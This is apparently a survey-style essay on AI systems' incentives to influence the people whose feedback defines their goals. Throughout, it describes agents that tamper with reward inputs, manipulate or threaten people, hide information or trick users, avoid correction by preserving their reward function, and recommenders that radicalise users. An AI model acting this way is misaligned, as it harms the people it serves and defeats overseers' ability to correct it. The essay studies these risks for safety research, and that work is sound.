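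The agents learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to in each situation. The researchers ran it 1,000 times for each set-up. They also trained a comparison agent whose target was the mother's answer, and treated her answer as correct when evaluating both agents. The table gives the value of the best policy in each case.

| What the agent expects the parents to say | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward by its own standard | Its true reward | Comparison agent's true reward |
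|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer from each, independently | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer from both, but unclear which | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first case, the agent can already predict the mother's answer, but its rule uses only answers it has heard. The money counts for half as much until the agent reaches her, so it walks four extra steps, to her and back, to ask a pointless question. Going straight to the money would have been better under both reward functions, so this is another certain loss.

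When both parents would say "doctor", the agent avoids the question. Asking the father and then fetching the stethoscope would give it 0.7. If it asks nobody, the banker function keeps half its weight, so the money is worth 5, or 4.9 after one step. By the correct standard, the agent has used a step and collected nothing of value. The comparison agent goes directly to the stethoscope.

In the third case, the process is unriggable, and the agent gains only a little by its own standard. The father is closer, so asking him saves two steps, or 0.2. But half the time he disagrees with the mother, and the agent then collects the wrong thing and ends up with −0.3. When they agree, it earns 5.2 on average, which brings the overall average to 2.45, about half of what it could have earned.

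The runs confirm that a simple learner can find the policies that the mathematics predicts. They don't show how often this would happen elsewhere, because the researchers chose the rewards and the learning rule. The third result also depends on their decision to treat the mother as the authority. It seems more generally true that an agent needs few abilities to steer its learning. This one can't persuade or mislead either parent, and can only choose whom to ask and whether to ask at all.

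### When the system can send any message

A system that can also talk to people has many more ways to steer them. *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a post that Armstrong and colleagues cite, describes a bot that controls access to the private part of an online forum. (Wireheading means getting reward by tampering with whatever produces it, instead of doing the task.) The bot earns reward for letting in users who have the right to enter, and it checks by asking whether they know a password.

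If the bot can only check what users type, or can also send them one fixed message asking for the password, it has no effect on who knows the password. But if it can send any message, its best policy is to tell everybody the password and then let them in. The process is now riggable, even though the reward and the check haven't changed.

As one reader objected, knowing a password was always a poor measure of having permission, but it worked well enough while the bot had no way to give out the password. Developers can therefore create an influence incentive by giving a system a more flexible way to communicate, without changing its reward.

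Chat assistants already have this flexibility, and people often judge them on the messages they write. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering* that a language model in training can shape the preference data it learns from, although they built the effect into the model themselves.

### Several people and several assistants

A system may also have a reason to steer somebody else's teacher. If another assistant learns its goal from its own user, then changing what that user says will change what the assistant does. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, illustrate this with two teams that are making vaccines during a pandemic. Each team has one person and one assistant, and only the person knows the team's preferences. If $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of the two types of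 vaccine, the team's reward is

$$R = \theta N_1 + (1 - \theta) N_2$$

where $\theta$ is between 0 and 1. Each person says which type they prefer, and the assistants then make either 90 of one type or 50 of each. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines. The person on the other team does best to give in and withhold their true preference, so their own assistant never learns it.

The proposed remedy, the shared value prior, has the assistant assume that different people want similar things, so what the other person says is also evidence about what its own user wants. Ward and colleagues argue more generally that a system will manipulate someone's action when controlling it is worth more than seeing what the person would have done. The shared value prior makes that information more valuable.

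In the vaccine game, the assistant no longer benefits from the threat if the two values of $\theta$ differ by less than 1/18. Fifty of each type are worth 50 to anybody, while ninety of the first type are worth $90\theta$, which is more than 50 only if $\theta$ is above 5/9. If one person prefers the first type and the other prefers the second, their values lie on opposite sides of 1/2 and less than 1/18 apart, so both are between 4/9 and 5/9. Both people would therefore be better off with 50 of each type than with 90 of either, but the assistant can find this out only if the other person answers honestly.

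This defence works in the example, but it is fragile. Ward and colleagues point out that people's values may not be similar, and that controlling the other person may still be worth more than learning from them. Some manipulation is itself informative, since a person who gives in to a threat reveals something about what they care about. An assistant that values information highly might also interrogate people to get as much of it as possible.

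The remedy also weakens as the assistant learns. In an informal version of the paper, Ward (2022) links this to the problem of updated deference from the off-switch game. Rohin Shah commented that the solution was therefore temporary at best. He was also wary of building in an assumption that might be false. Ward agreed and wasn't sure whether to endorse the shared value prior, but still thought an assumption that encourages cooperation was the right type of solution. He suggested that assistants might stay uncertain for longer if people were themselves unsure of their preferences, or if the model allowed preferences to change over time.

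Manipulation by one system also damages the evidence that others rely on. Ward proves that if a manipulator can make a person behave in any way it likes, and chooses that behaviour without regard to the person's values, then nobody can infer anything about those values from the behaviour. Real manipulators rarely have that much control, so the loss would usually be smaller. But an observer can lose information even when there is no manipulation, because it may be unable to rule manipulation out. If a delivery app had been promoting one restaurant for months, an order from that restaurant might reflect the household's taste or the app's promotion. The dinner assistant would need to know how the app chooses whom to target to tell which.

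### The cost of settling the rule in advance

To make learning uninfluenceable, designers have to define many things before the system starts. If the rule is to ask a parent, they need to define "ask" and "parent". Armstrong and colleagues note that this may require solving the symbol grounding problem, which is how to connect a system's internal symbols to the things they are supposed to stand for. Their own method for making any learning process uninfluenceable relies on what people would have said if the system had acted differently, and it requires equally precise definitions.

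Designers may also get the rule wrong, and giving a capable system a fixed goal is a serious risk. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe. To avoid this without limiting the system's capabilities, designers would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what people want. The result depends on those conditions, but it is a strong reason to keep the ability to correct a system's goal after it starts acting.

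Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it is running, it will almost certainly be riggable. They suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier for people to specify and to change at run time.

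## Does inferring values remove the incentive to influence people?

Designers can avoid settling every detail of a learning rule in advance by having the system pursue what people value and treat whatever they do and say as evidence of it. A dinner assistant built this way would gain nothing from getting a hungry household to say yes at nine o'clock, because it scores only if they get a meal they wanted. *AssistanceZero*, for example, makes the strong claim that assistance games, which take this approach, remove incentives for deception. The claim is largely right about one kind of influence, which is steering people in order to change the system's own goal.

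### Tracing paths from action to reward

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use causal diagrams to check whether a system has a reason to influence something. The diagram shows the system's actions, its rewards and the relevant features of the world, with an arrow wherever one of these can directly affect another. Influencing something can be a means to reward only if it lies on a path of arrows from one of the system's actions to its reward. If the dinner assistant scores a point for every proposal the household accepts, one such path is

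$$\text{late proposal} \to \text{hunger} \to \text{acceptance} \to \text{reward}$$

The assistant can therefore get reward by making people hungry, but not by changing last year's receipts, because its actions can't affect them.

Now suppose the reward depends on how good the dinner is. The household's answer to a question then affects the reward only by changing what the assistant orders. When a piece of information affects the reward only through the system's own later actions, the system's only possible reason to influence that information is to make it more informative.

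The test can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists, since an arrow shows only that an effect is possible. If the diagram is right, the result holds however capable the system becomes.

### Five agents among rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a small grid world in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

$$R = \theta_{\text{diamond}} \times \text{diamonds in the goal} + \theta_{\text{rock}} \times \text{rocks in the goal}$$

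where each $\theta$ is either +1 or −1. The user wants diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks instead. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects the settings. The agent can also change them itself by stepping on two special tiles.

A standard agent maximises the reward it receives, whatever reward function is in place at the time. Two other agents judge all future outcomes by the reward function they have now. One takes into account that a later change to its reward function would make it pursue something else. The other plans as if it would always pursue its current function.

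The remaining two agents are learners. A direct learner tries to maximise the reward function the user intends and treats the user's corrections as evidence of it. A counterfactual learner maximises the reward function it would have received if it had followed a fixed safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there.

The results depend on up to three assumptions about the reward function or, for the direct learner, about the user's feedback. The reward function or feedback is "private" if it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. It is "uninformative" if it reveals nothing about how the world works. Rewards are "outcome-based" if they depend on what happens in the world and not on later feedback or later versions of the reward function.

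| Agent | What it does | Incentive that may remain | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Sets both values to +1 and gathers rocks and diamonds | To change its reward function | None |
| Uses its current function, plans around changes | Avoids the user and the tiles, and gathers rocks | To preserve its reward function | Private, uninformative, outcome-based |
| Uses its current function, ignores changes | Walks past the user, leaves the tiles alone, and gathers diamonds | None | Private, outcome-based |
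| Direct learner | Visits the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds | To make feedback more informative | All three, and a sound prior and human model |
| Counterfactual learner | Works out that the safe policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, and gathers them | To learn more about what its reward function would have been | All three, and good predictions about the safe policy |

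The agent that ignores changes gathers diamonds partly because the shortest way out of its corner leads past the user. It has no reason to seek or avoid correction. The direct learner goes to the user because the correction is useful to it. Both learners can also prepare for several possible goals, which may make them more careful about side effects.

Designers who use the current reward function have to decide whether they care more about protecting it from accidents or letting people change it. Their choice of training method may settle this without their noticing. Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning tends to produce agents that ignore changes to the reward function, while some versions of a related method called SARSA tend to produce agents that take them into account when planning.

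The three assumptions can fail in realistic ways. If others can read an agent's reward function, the agent may change it to convince them that it will cooperate. If the user's reaction to a change would reveal something useful, an agent that plans around changes may make one just to see the reaction. Feedback is also often not private. In the vaccine example from Ward and colleagues, what a person says also determines what another assistant does, so an assistant with a fixed goal can still gain by changing what the person says.

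### The sealed envelope

A sealed envelope helps show why the two learners can't gain by changing their goal. Before the dinner assistant starts work, the household writes either "pizza" or "curry" on a card and seals it in an envelope, which nobody opens until the end of the year. The two words are equally likely. Suppose the card is the assistant's target. A matching pizza dinner then scores 10, a matching curry dinner scores only 6 because the curry house is slow, and a dinner that doesn't match the card scores 0.

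If the assistant asks early in the evening, the household will tell it what they wrote on the card. If it waits until they are very hungry, they will say "pizza" regardless of what they wrote. The table compares the average scores with those of an assistant whose target is the household's answer.

| | The answer is the target | The card is the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Ask early** | 8 | 8 |
| **Wait until they are hungry** | 10 | 5 |

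Waiting gains 2 points when the answer is the target, because it guarantees the easier goal. It loses 3 when the card is the target. The household would say "pizza" in either case, so the assistant learns nothing about the card from their answer and can only guess.

This is uninfluenceable learning, because the card is a fact that the assistant's actions can't change. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* describes the basic case, where all uncertainty about the reward function comes from uncertainty about how the world was at the start. The assistant can safely gather more clues. If it found an old diary full of praise for curry, it would expect the card to read "curry" whichever member of the household it asked next. *Why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* uses diaries to make the same point about the child who asks a parent.

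A card written in January can't mention the Ethiopian restaurant that opens in March. A counterfactual learner could instead use the card the household would have written in December if the assistant had been switched off all year. That card could include the restaurant, since the household might have found it without help. If the assistant spent the year serving increasingly salty food, the household might actually ask for salt in December, but the hypothetical card would stay the same. The assistant therefore gains nothing by changing the household's tastes to make its goal easier.

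The envelope is imaginary, so the assistant has to predict what the card would say. The designers also have to choose what the assistant does in the imagined year. Switching it off is a simple choice for a dinner assistant, but it would be much less clear for a system that a whole hospital relied on.

### When the human model leaves something out

A direct learner needs a human model because it can't observe people's values directly. Everitt and colleagues point out that the system can't learn this model from its own data, because it never observes the intended reward function or the rewards that follow from it, so the designer has to supply the model. Designers usually choose the Boltzmann rule, but people whom the system has influenced may not follow it.

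The canteen example shows how much can depend on an omission. With a reliability $\beta$ of 1, three choices of cake in a row raised the probability that the customer preferred cake from 50% to 95%. Now suppose the cake stands in a bright display that adds one unit to its appeal, whatever the customer values. A customer who prefers cake by one unit will now choose as if cake were two units better, and take it 88% of the time. A customer who prefers apples by one unit will be torn between the two and take cake half the time. Each choice of cake therefore multiplies the odds by

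$$\frac{0.88}{0.50} \approx 1.76$$

instead of 2.7. Three choices bring the odds to about 5.5 to 1, or a probability of 85%. A system that ignores the display will still report 95%, although it would really need six choices of cake to be that confident.

If the system controls the display and understands its effect, it has a reason to leave the display off. From a single choice, it can guess the customer's preference correctly 73% of the time without the display, but only 69% of the time with it. A good human model discourages this kind of influence because it makes the customer's choice weaker evidence of their preference.

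A system that doesn't model the effect has no such reason. It might turn the display on because the canteen is dark, then mistake the extra cake sales for a preference. It ends up with the wrong values and too much confidence in them, even though it isn't trying to steer anybody.

The counterfactual learner avoids part of this problem because it only needs to predict which reward function people would have given it. It can learn this from experience if people's corrections follow stable patterns that would be the same under the safe policy. These are strong conditions, and both kinds of learner can require a lot of computing power.

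### The dispute over cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

A dispute about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original assistance game, centred on systems that have a poor human model but are good at predicting what people will do. Armstrong (2016), in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process*, argued that the method would lead to manipulation. If the system assumes that people are perfectly rational, and can also predict and manipulate their behaviour, it could force them to confirm whichever reward function is easiest to maximise. Giving the system a wider range of human models wouldn't help, in his view, because it could manipulate its choice among those too.

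Paul Christiano, who a year later co-wrote the paper that introduced the modern form of RLHF, replied that the method treats people's values as fixed before the system first acts. He couldn't construct a Bayesian system that behaved as Armstrong described, even with an inaccurate model of humans. For example, a system might wrongly assume that whatever people say they want is what they want. Because it treats what they want as fixed, it would also assume that its actions can't change what they say, so it would have no incentive to try.

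Jessica Taylor, another AI safety researcher, gave an example with numbers. A system thinks there is a 40% chance that a person likes heroin. Heroin is worth +5 to someone who likes it and −5 to someone who doesn't. The system assumes that, with or without the drug, the person will report their preference correctly 80% of the time. Giving the person heroin has an expected value of

$$0.4 \times 5 + 0.6 \times (-5) = -1$$

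and the system would learn just as much from the person's answer without doing so. It therefore doesn't give them the drug. It would be wrong about how an addicted person answers, but this mistake gives it no reason to cause an addiction.

The result changes if the system uses one model to predict what people will say and another to interpret it. Suppose the first model correctly predicts that anyone given heroin will ask for more, while the second still treats that request as 80% reliable. The system can then predict that, after the request, it will put the chance that the person likes heroin at 73%. Judged by that probability, giving them the drug is worth about +2.3, so the system does it. Taylor described a design like this while trying to reconstruct Armstrong's argument. She objected that it was inconsistent with the published method and that, as far as she knew, nobody had recommended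 it.

Armstrong said he meant something different. His system could interpret people as valuing heroin only if it has been forced on them, or only if an unrelated event that always accompanies the forcing has occurred. A person's behaviour before and after the injection would then look perfectly rational. He also gave the example of threatening someone with a gun until they say they are maximally happy. A system that assumes people are rational would conclude that this person loves being threatened.

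The heroin version of this argument is incomplete, because a request for more heroin shows what the person prefers once addicted, but not that they are glad to be addicted. The gun example fills this gap, because the person says they have never been happier. But even here the system's goal stays the same, and it acts on a false belief about what people have valued all along.

Christiano and Taylor therefore seem to be right about the incentive, as long as the system uses a single consistent model in which behaviour follows from values. Armstrong is right that this offers little protection to someone whose assistant has the wrong model. Christiano himself doubted that anyone could build a good enough model, and thought this would be a more direct criticism of the method.

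The two-model design may also be more common than the dispute suggests, since developers can end up with it unintentionally. If they train a policy by trial and error to maximise people's ratings, it can learn to do whatever raises them, including influencing people in ways the reward model doesn't account for. The policy then reflects how people actually respond, while the reward model still treats their responses as accurate evidence of what they value.

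### Forcing answers and ignoring them

A learner with a fixed target still has an incentive to get better information about it, and its methods can be unpleasant for the people who have that information. Everitt and colleagues mention a system that forcefully interrogates its user. Suppose ordinary questions let the dinner assistant choose the right meal 90% of the time, and a long interrogation would raise this to 100%. If the right meal is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the interrogation gains 36.5 over a year of dinners. An assistant that estimates the household's distress at 20 would therefore go ahead with the interrogation.

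A direct learner takes the distress into account, because people's dislike of interrogation is part of what they value. If it knew the true cost was 50, it would leave them alone. But it is still learning what they value, and it may find out how much they hate being interrogated only by interrogating them.

Both learners can also ignore a correction that people mean. A direct learner with a wrong model of the human may treat the correction as a mistake, like the assistant that sent chicken when the daughter ordered lentils.

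A counterfactual learner can ignore a correction even if it understands it. Suppose the assistant orders a cashew dish that the household would never have bought, and their son gets a rash. They tell it never to order cashews again. If the assistant had been switched off all year, nobody would have discovered the allergy or given that instruction, so the instruction wouldn't appear on the imagined card. The assistant therefore has no reason to follow the instruction unless the card contains something more general, such as a wish to stay healthy.

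Everitt and colleagues propose combining the learners with the agent that ignores changes. The system would infer the intended reward function but plan as if its learning process would never change, so it would have no reason to stop people from replacing that process. If the inference caused trouble, people could switch to a process that returns the current reward function. This protects their ability to step in, though they still have to notice that something is wrong.

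### Confusing the message with the goal

A system may also be able to tamper with the evidence it uses to judge whether it has achieved its goal. In another grid world from Everitt and colleagues, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds on its own camera lens. If its reward depends on what the camera shows, it can score best by covering the lens with these pictures and walking to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on the agent's beliefs instead, since an agent that knows where the pictures came from won't believe it has collected any diamonds. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly.

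Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that the problem is more fundamental when a system has to learn what its goal is. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains this with a magic box that shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. The box is always right, so nobody has made a mistake in specifying the goal.

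The agent's reward could depend on how good the world is or on the number that reaches the camera. These have always matched, so past data can't show which explanation is right. The agent could find out by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If its reward goes up, it has learned that reward depends on the camera's input, and it can then get the most reward by controlling the camera.

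Cohen extends the argument to anything a system treats as evidence about its goal. Cohen and colleagues say the agent can't tell a message from what the message refers to. For example, a chat assistant that learns what to do partly from users who say "perfect, that's great" could come to treat those words as the goal and look for other ways to produce them.

The argument assumes that the agent is advanced enough to test explanations of its reward, that its actions give it enough power to intervene, and that it does not start with a strong bias towards the explanation its designers intended. Cohen thinks this bias would have to be enormous to prevent the problem.

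An exact assistance game has such a bias built in. Under its rules, the reward depends on the person's goal, and everything the person does is only evidence of that goal. This is why the argument doesn't contradict the results for the direct learner. Developers can only approximate the solution to a large assistance game, though, and Cohen and colleagues argue that approximate solutions can fail in a similar way. They also discuss inverse reinforcement learning as a possible remedy, but have concerns about it.

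### Hiding information to help someone

Even an assistant that knows exactly what a person values may have a reason to influence what they see. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) study games in which the person and the assistant may each see only part of the situation. An assistant interferes with observations if its action gives the person less information than an otherwise equivalent action would have.

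In one example from Emmons and colleagues, this kind of game encourages openness. An assistant tries to install some software, which works half the time, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment is worth +1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Logging is off, so the person can't tell whether the installation worked and does best to skip the experiment, scoring 0. If the assistant turns logging back on, the person runs the experiment only when the installation worked and scores 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its own failures, whereas earlier work found that RLHF can reward a system for hiding error messages. Emmons and colleagues also prove that an assistant with no private information never needs to interfere, provided the person also plays optimally.

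When the assistant has private information, hiding things can be a way to share it. Suppose a person is choosing from a list of software versions, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the person's computer. If the assistant can't send a message, its best option is to remove the incompatible versions from the list. A person who knows that the assistant removes only incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. If the assistant can explain which versions work, it no longer needs to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues caution that explanations take up people's time and may be misunderstood.

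The assistant may also mislead someone to find out what they want. In another example, a person cares a lot about whether a computer has a powerful graphics chip, and only slightly about who made its main processor. Neither of the two available computers has the chip, so the assistant learns nothing about the stronger preference by watching the person choose between them. It will need to know that preference later, when it chooses a computer for them. It can learn more by making one of the computers look as if it had the chip. A system that shares the person's goal therefore has a reason to trick them. The reason disappears if the two can communicate freely, but Emmons and colleagues point out that asking before every decision would be tedious.

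Human error gives the assistant another reason to hold information back. A person has to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual says which setting is better and by how much, while a short summary says only which is better. With the summary, the person treats the better setting as worth 4, its average value. If the person follows the Boltzmann rule with a $\beta$ of 1, the results are:

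| What the assistant shows | Chance of picking the better setting | Average value |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 98% | 3.93 |
| Full manual, better setting worth 1 | 73% | 0.73 |
| Full manual, better setting worth 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Full manual, average of both cases | 87% | 3.86 |

The assistant does slightly better by showing the summary. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The example doesn't test whether people choose better from a short summary than from a long manual, though many probably would.

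Emmons and colleagues also simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two random numbers between 0 and 1. The person saw only the first number, and the assistant saw the second number for some of the products. The assistant could hide products from the person, but this also hid their first numbers, which only the person could see.

When the assistant saw nothing, hiding products only did harm. The more it saw, the more products it was worth hiding. When the assistant saw two of the numbers and the person chose almost at random, it did best to hide four of the five products, which meant making the choice for the person. When the person chose more carefully, hiding too many products wasted what they knew. An assistant that underestimated how carefully someone chooses would therefore make too many decisions for them.

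Emmons and colleagues call this "interference" instead of "deception" because people who know the assistant's policy can allow for what it might be hiding and still form accurate beliefs, though they may be less certain. But few users know their assistant's policy, and someone who sees a list of three versions may have no idea that there were ten. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could tell users when they hide something and let users override that choice.

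## Which values should count when the system can change them?

The card in the sealed envelope records what the household wanted in January. After a year of dinners, the household may want something else, and if the assistant chose the dinners, it helped cause the change. A system that infers values has no reason to rig its own goal, but somebody still has to decide which values it should infer. These could be the values the household held in January, those it holds in December, or those it holds at each meal.

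### Changed answers and changed values

If the assistant waits until the household is hungry to ask what they want, their answers change but their tastes don't, and a learner with a good human model could correct for this. But if the assistant has gradually taught them to like saltier food, they would ask for salt even on a full stomach. A better human model would confirm that they now like saltier food, but it wouldn't show whether the assistant was right to change their taste.

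Experiments have to rely on what people report, so the best clue to whether their values have changed is often how long the change lasts. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people talked to a language model that acted as a thinking partner and did not name any values or argue for anything. Their value priorities shifted about as much as in studies that set out to change them, but the shift had receded by the next task. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) tested chatbots that pushed people towards stricter or more lenient moral judgements, and the effect lasted at least 14 days. That looks more like a change in values, although a lasting change in people's factual beliefs could produce the same ratings.

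Methods that learn from people blur the difference further. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, note that these methods pick up whatever affects a person's judgement at the time, including beliefs, moods and hunger. Someone who has just eaten breakfast no longer wants it, but it seems odd to call this a change of values. Carroll and colleagues agree, but they doubt that anyone can fully separate such factors from values. They therefore use "reward function" for whatever a good learning method would infer from a person at a given moment, and ask what a system should do when that function changes.

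### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Their model, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, includes the person among the things that a system's actions can change. At each step the world is in a state $s_t$ and the person is in a cognitive state $\theta_t$, which covers everything that affects their judgement. The system's action $a_t$ can affect both:

$$(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1}) \sim \mathcal{T}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

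Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same event can have different scores in different states. A policy may be the best according to the person's present reward function but terrible according to a later one, and the model does not specify which should count.

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content or leave him alone. He becomes a conspiracy theorist after one exposure and reverts after one step without it.

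| | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob as he is** | 10 | −100 |
| **Bob as a conspiracy theorist** | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the system maximises Bob's reactions of the moment, scoring each step by the values he holds at that step. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one +100. Over two steps, showing him the content throughout scores 0 and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, the scores are 100 and 30, so a system that plans for more than two steps converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because they add up clicks and each click reflects the user's values at the time.

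Even if the numbers are right, Bob's much greater satisfaction after conversion justifies converting him only if we assume that rewards add up over time and that a point for Bob now is worth the same as a point for Bob later. Philosophers and economists dispute both assumptions. Bob also can't protect himself by reporting a number lower than −100, because the conspiracy theorist could raise his own numbers in response, and the two could go on like this forever.

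A second example makes the objective look worse, because both selves prefer to be left alone, by 5 points a step. The original self gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, while the influenced self gives 25 and 20. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone scores 50, while influencing them on every step except the last scores 185. The system therefore influences the person against the preference of both selves, because the influenced self gives higher scores to both options. Carroll and colleagues think a system should respect a judgement that all of a person's selves share, though a defender of the objective might say that the influenced self is happier.

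They also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise. While tired, she hates being nudged (−100), but once she has energy, she wants the nudges (+100). These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and would be appalled by what happens to Bob, but a rule based only on the numbers has to treat the two cases alike.

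A fuller description would presumably distinguish the two cases, for instance by including what Diana asked for when she signed up. Carroll and colleagues accept that the model leaves things out. But they argue that a real system would have to learn everything relevant from people, across every kind of influence it might have, and could easily fail to distinguish two cases that call for opposite treatment.

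### Holding people to their first values

One solution is to score everything by the values the person had at the start. The system then gets no credit for winning anyone over, so it leaves Bob alone. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers learn his values, the system shows him conspiracy content at every step. If he later drops those beliefs, it brings him back to them against his current wishes.

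Carroll and colleagues use the term "reward lock-in" for cases where a system keeps people's values as they were when it was trained. In their example, developers train a therapy chatbot for Charlie while he endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot then encourages those ways of thinking, although Charlie might have come to question them by himself. Retraining on fresh data may not help, because someone whose values the system has kept from changing will just confirm the old ones.

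Lock-in can also happen in a task that looks harmless. Carroll and colleagues imagine a player in the cooking game *Overcooked* who likes delivering soups and has no interest in handling onions, but would come to enjoy it after delivering a few onions. A robot that optimizes for the player's initial preferences has an incentive to stop them from ever putting an onion in a pot, even when the onion would raise the team's score.

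Serving fixed values can also change a person. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this, but his assistant could motivate him to. If he does become a poet, he will hate it, which the example scores as −10 per step. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even after he has changed and wants to stop.

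Derek's assistant has no reason to tamper with its goal, which stays fixed. In the causal diagrams that Everitt and colleagues use, a system has an incentive to influence someone only if doing so can be a means to reward, and Derek's change of heart is a side effect. Under Carroll and colleagues' broader definition, the incentive exists if every best policy makes the person develop differently than if the system had done nothing. Derek's assistant has an incentive by that definition. The broader definition seems more useful to Derek, because he is equally miserable whether or not changing him was a means to reward.

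### Static and dynamic alignment

Some writers call a system statically aligned if it keeps pursuing what people wanted when developers trained it, and dynamically aligned if it pursues whatever they want now. These terms describe the system's goal, while static and active feedback differ in when the data arrive. An assistant could get active feedback every evening and use it only to work out what the household wanted in January. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 400 papers and criticised the field for often treating alignment as static and one-way, even though people's values change as they use AI.

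The main argument for dynamic alignment is that people learn, and today's moral views may look bad to later generations. But a dynamically aligned system has to keep monitoring what people want, which reduces their privacy, and it has to choose between conflicting wishes. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. A system that follows Alice's current wishes orders the food. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it might even try to ease her worries about her health, because she is easier to satisfy when she isn't worried.

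Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to study how an out-of-date record can hold people back. Their simplest version has one user and one assistant:

$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M)$$

Here $V$ is the user's values, $M$ is the assistant's record of them, and $E$ is the set of values that would suit current conditions. A dot means the rate of change. The assistant pulls the user towards its record with strength $\alpha$, the user adapts to conditions at rate $w$, and the record catches up with the user at rate $\lambda$. If conditions change at a steady speed $v$, the user ends up behind them by

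$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

Without an assistant, the user would lag behind conditions by $v/w$. The assistant doubles this lag under the paper's default settings, where $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are both 0.1. It multiplies the lag by 11 if the record updates ten times more slowly, and lengthens it by only 10% if the record updates ten times faster. If the record never updates, the user keeps falling further behind, changing at only a third of the speed of conditions with the default $w$ of 0.05.

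The user may not notice. In the model, people use an assistant less when its record differs from their own values, but the pull keeps the two close together even when both are out of date. Tomašev and colleagues also simulated 1,000 users, each with their own assistant. After a large, sudden change in conditions, users with a weak pull soon recovered. Those with a strong pull stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants.

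In the model, an assistant can only pull people towards their past, so it is unsurprising that a stronger pull slows them down. The model is more informative about how much it helps to update faster. Adapting to conditions also counts as success in the model, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting a change in society can be morally necessary. Faster updating would not help Bob, because an up-to-date record would show that he loves conspiracy content.

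### How far ahead the system plans

A system accounts for the lasting effects of its influence only if it plans far enough ahead, so choosing the right planning horizon might remove its incentive to influence people. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether the horizon should be short or long. Carroll and colleagues reconcile the two views by showing that the horizon affects influence in three ways.

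A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If it takes 20 steps to get someone hooked on a habit, a system that trains on ten-step episodes can't discover how to do it. Influence that lowers reward at first also has more time to make up the loss, as it does with Bob from the third step. Carroll and colleagues consider a person with two possible selves, where the change is permanent and nothing happens by chance. They prove that if the changed person would yield more reward per step in the long run, then with a long enough horizon every optimal policy under real-time reward changes them.

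But a longer horizon can also reveal the downsides of influencing users. Clickbait gets a click now but leaves the user disillusioned with later recommendations, so a system that optimizes only one step ahead will recommend it, while one with a longer horizon may not. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons.

The same influence can become worthwhile and later stop being worthwhile. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the system gets a reward of 1 per step for leaving a person alone. If it influences them, it gets −10 on each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, with the reward eventually falling below zero.

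| Steps planned | Total if left alone | Total if influenced |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

A designer who knew these numbers could pick a horizon below 6 or above 15. But real systems can influence users in many ways, each with its own thresholds, and a horizon long enough to get rid of clickbait may also be long enough for the system to learn to addict users.

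Developers also cannot easily be sure that a system's horizon is short. A recommender may choose only the next video, but base that choice on a prediction of how long the user will stay. Carroll and colleagues show that if its developers keep retraining it on the results, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up with the same policy as a system that plans ahead. Some training methods combine a short horizon with people's judgement of the long-term effects, but shortening the horizon alone is no guarantee.

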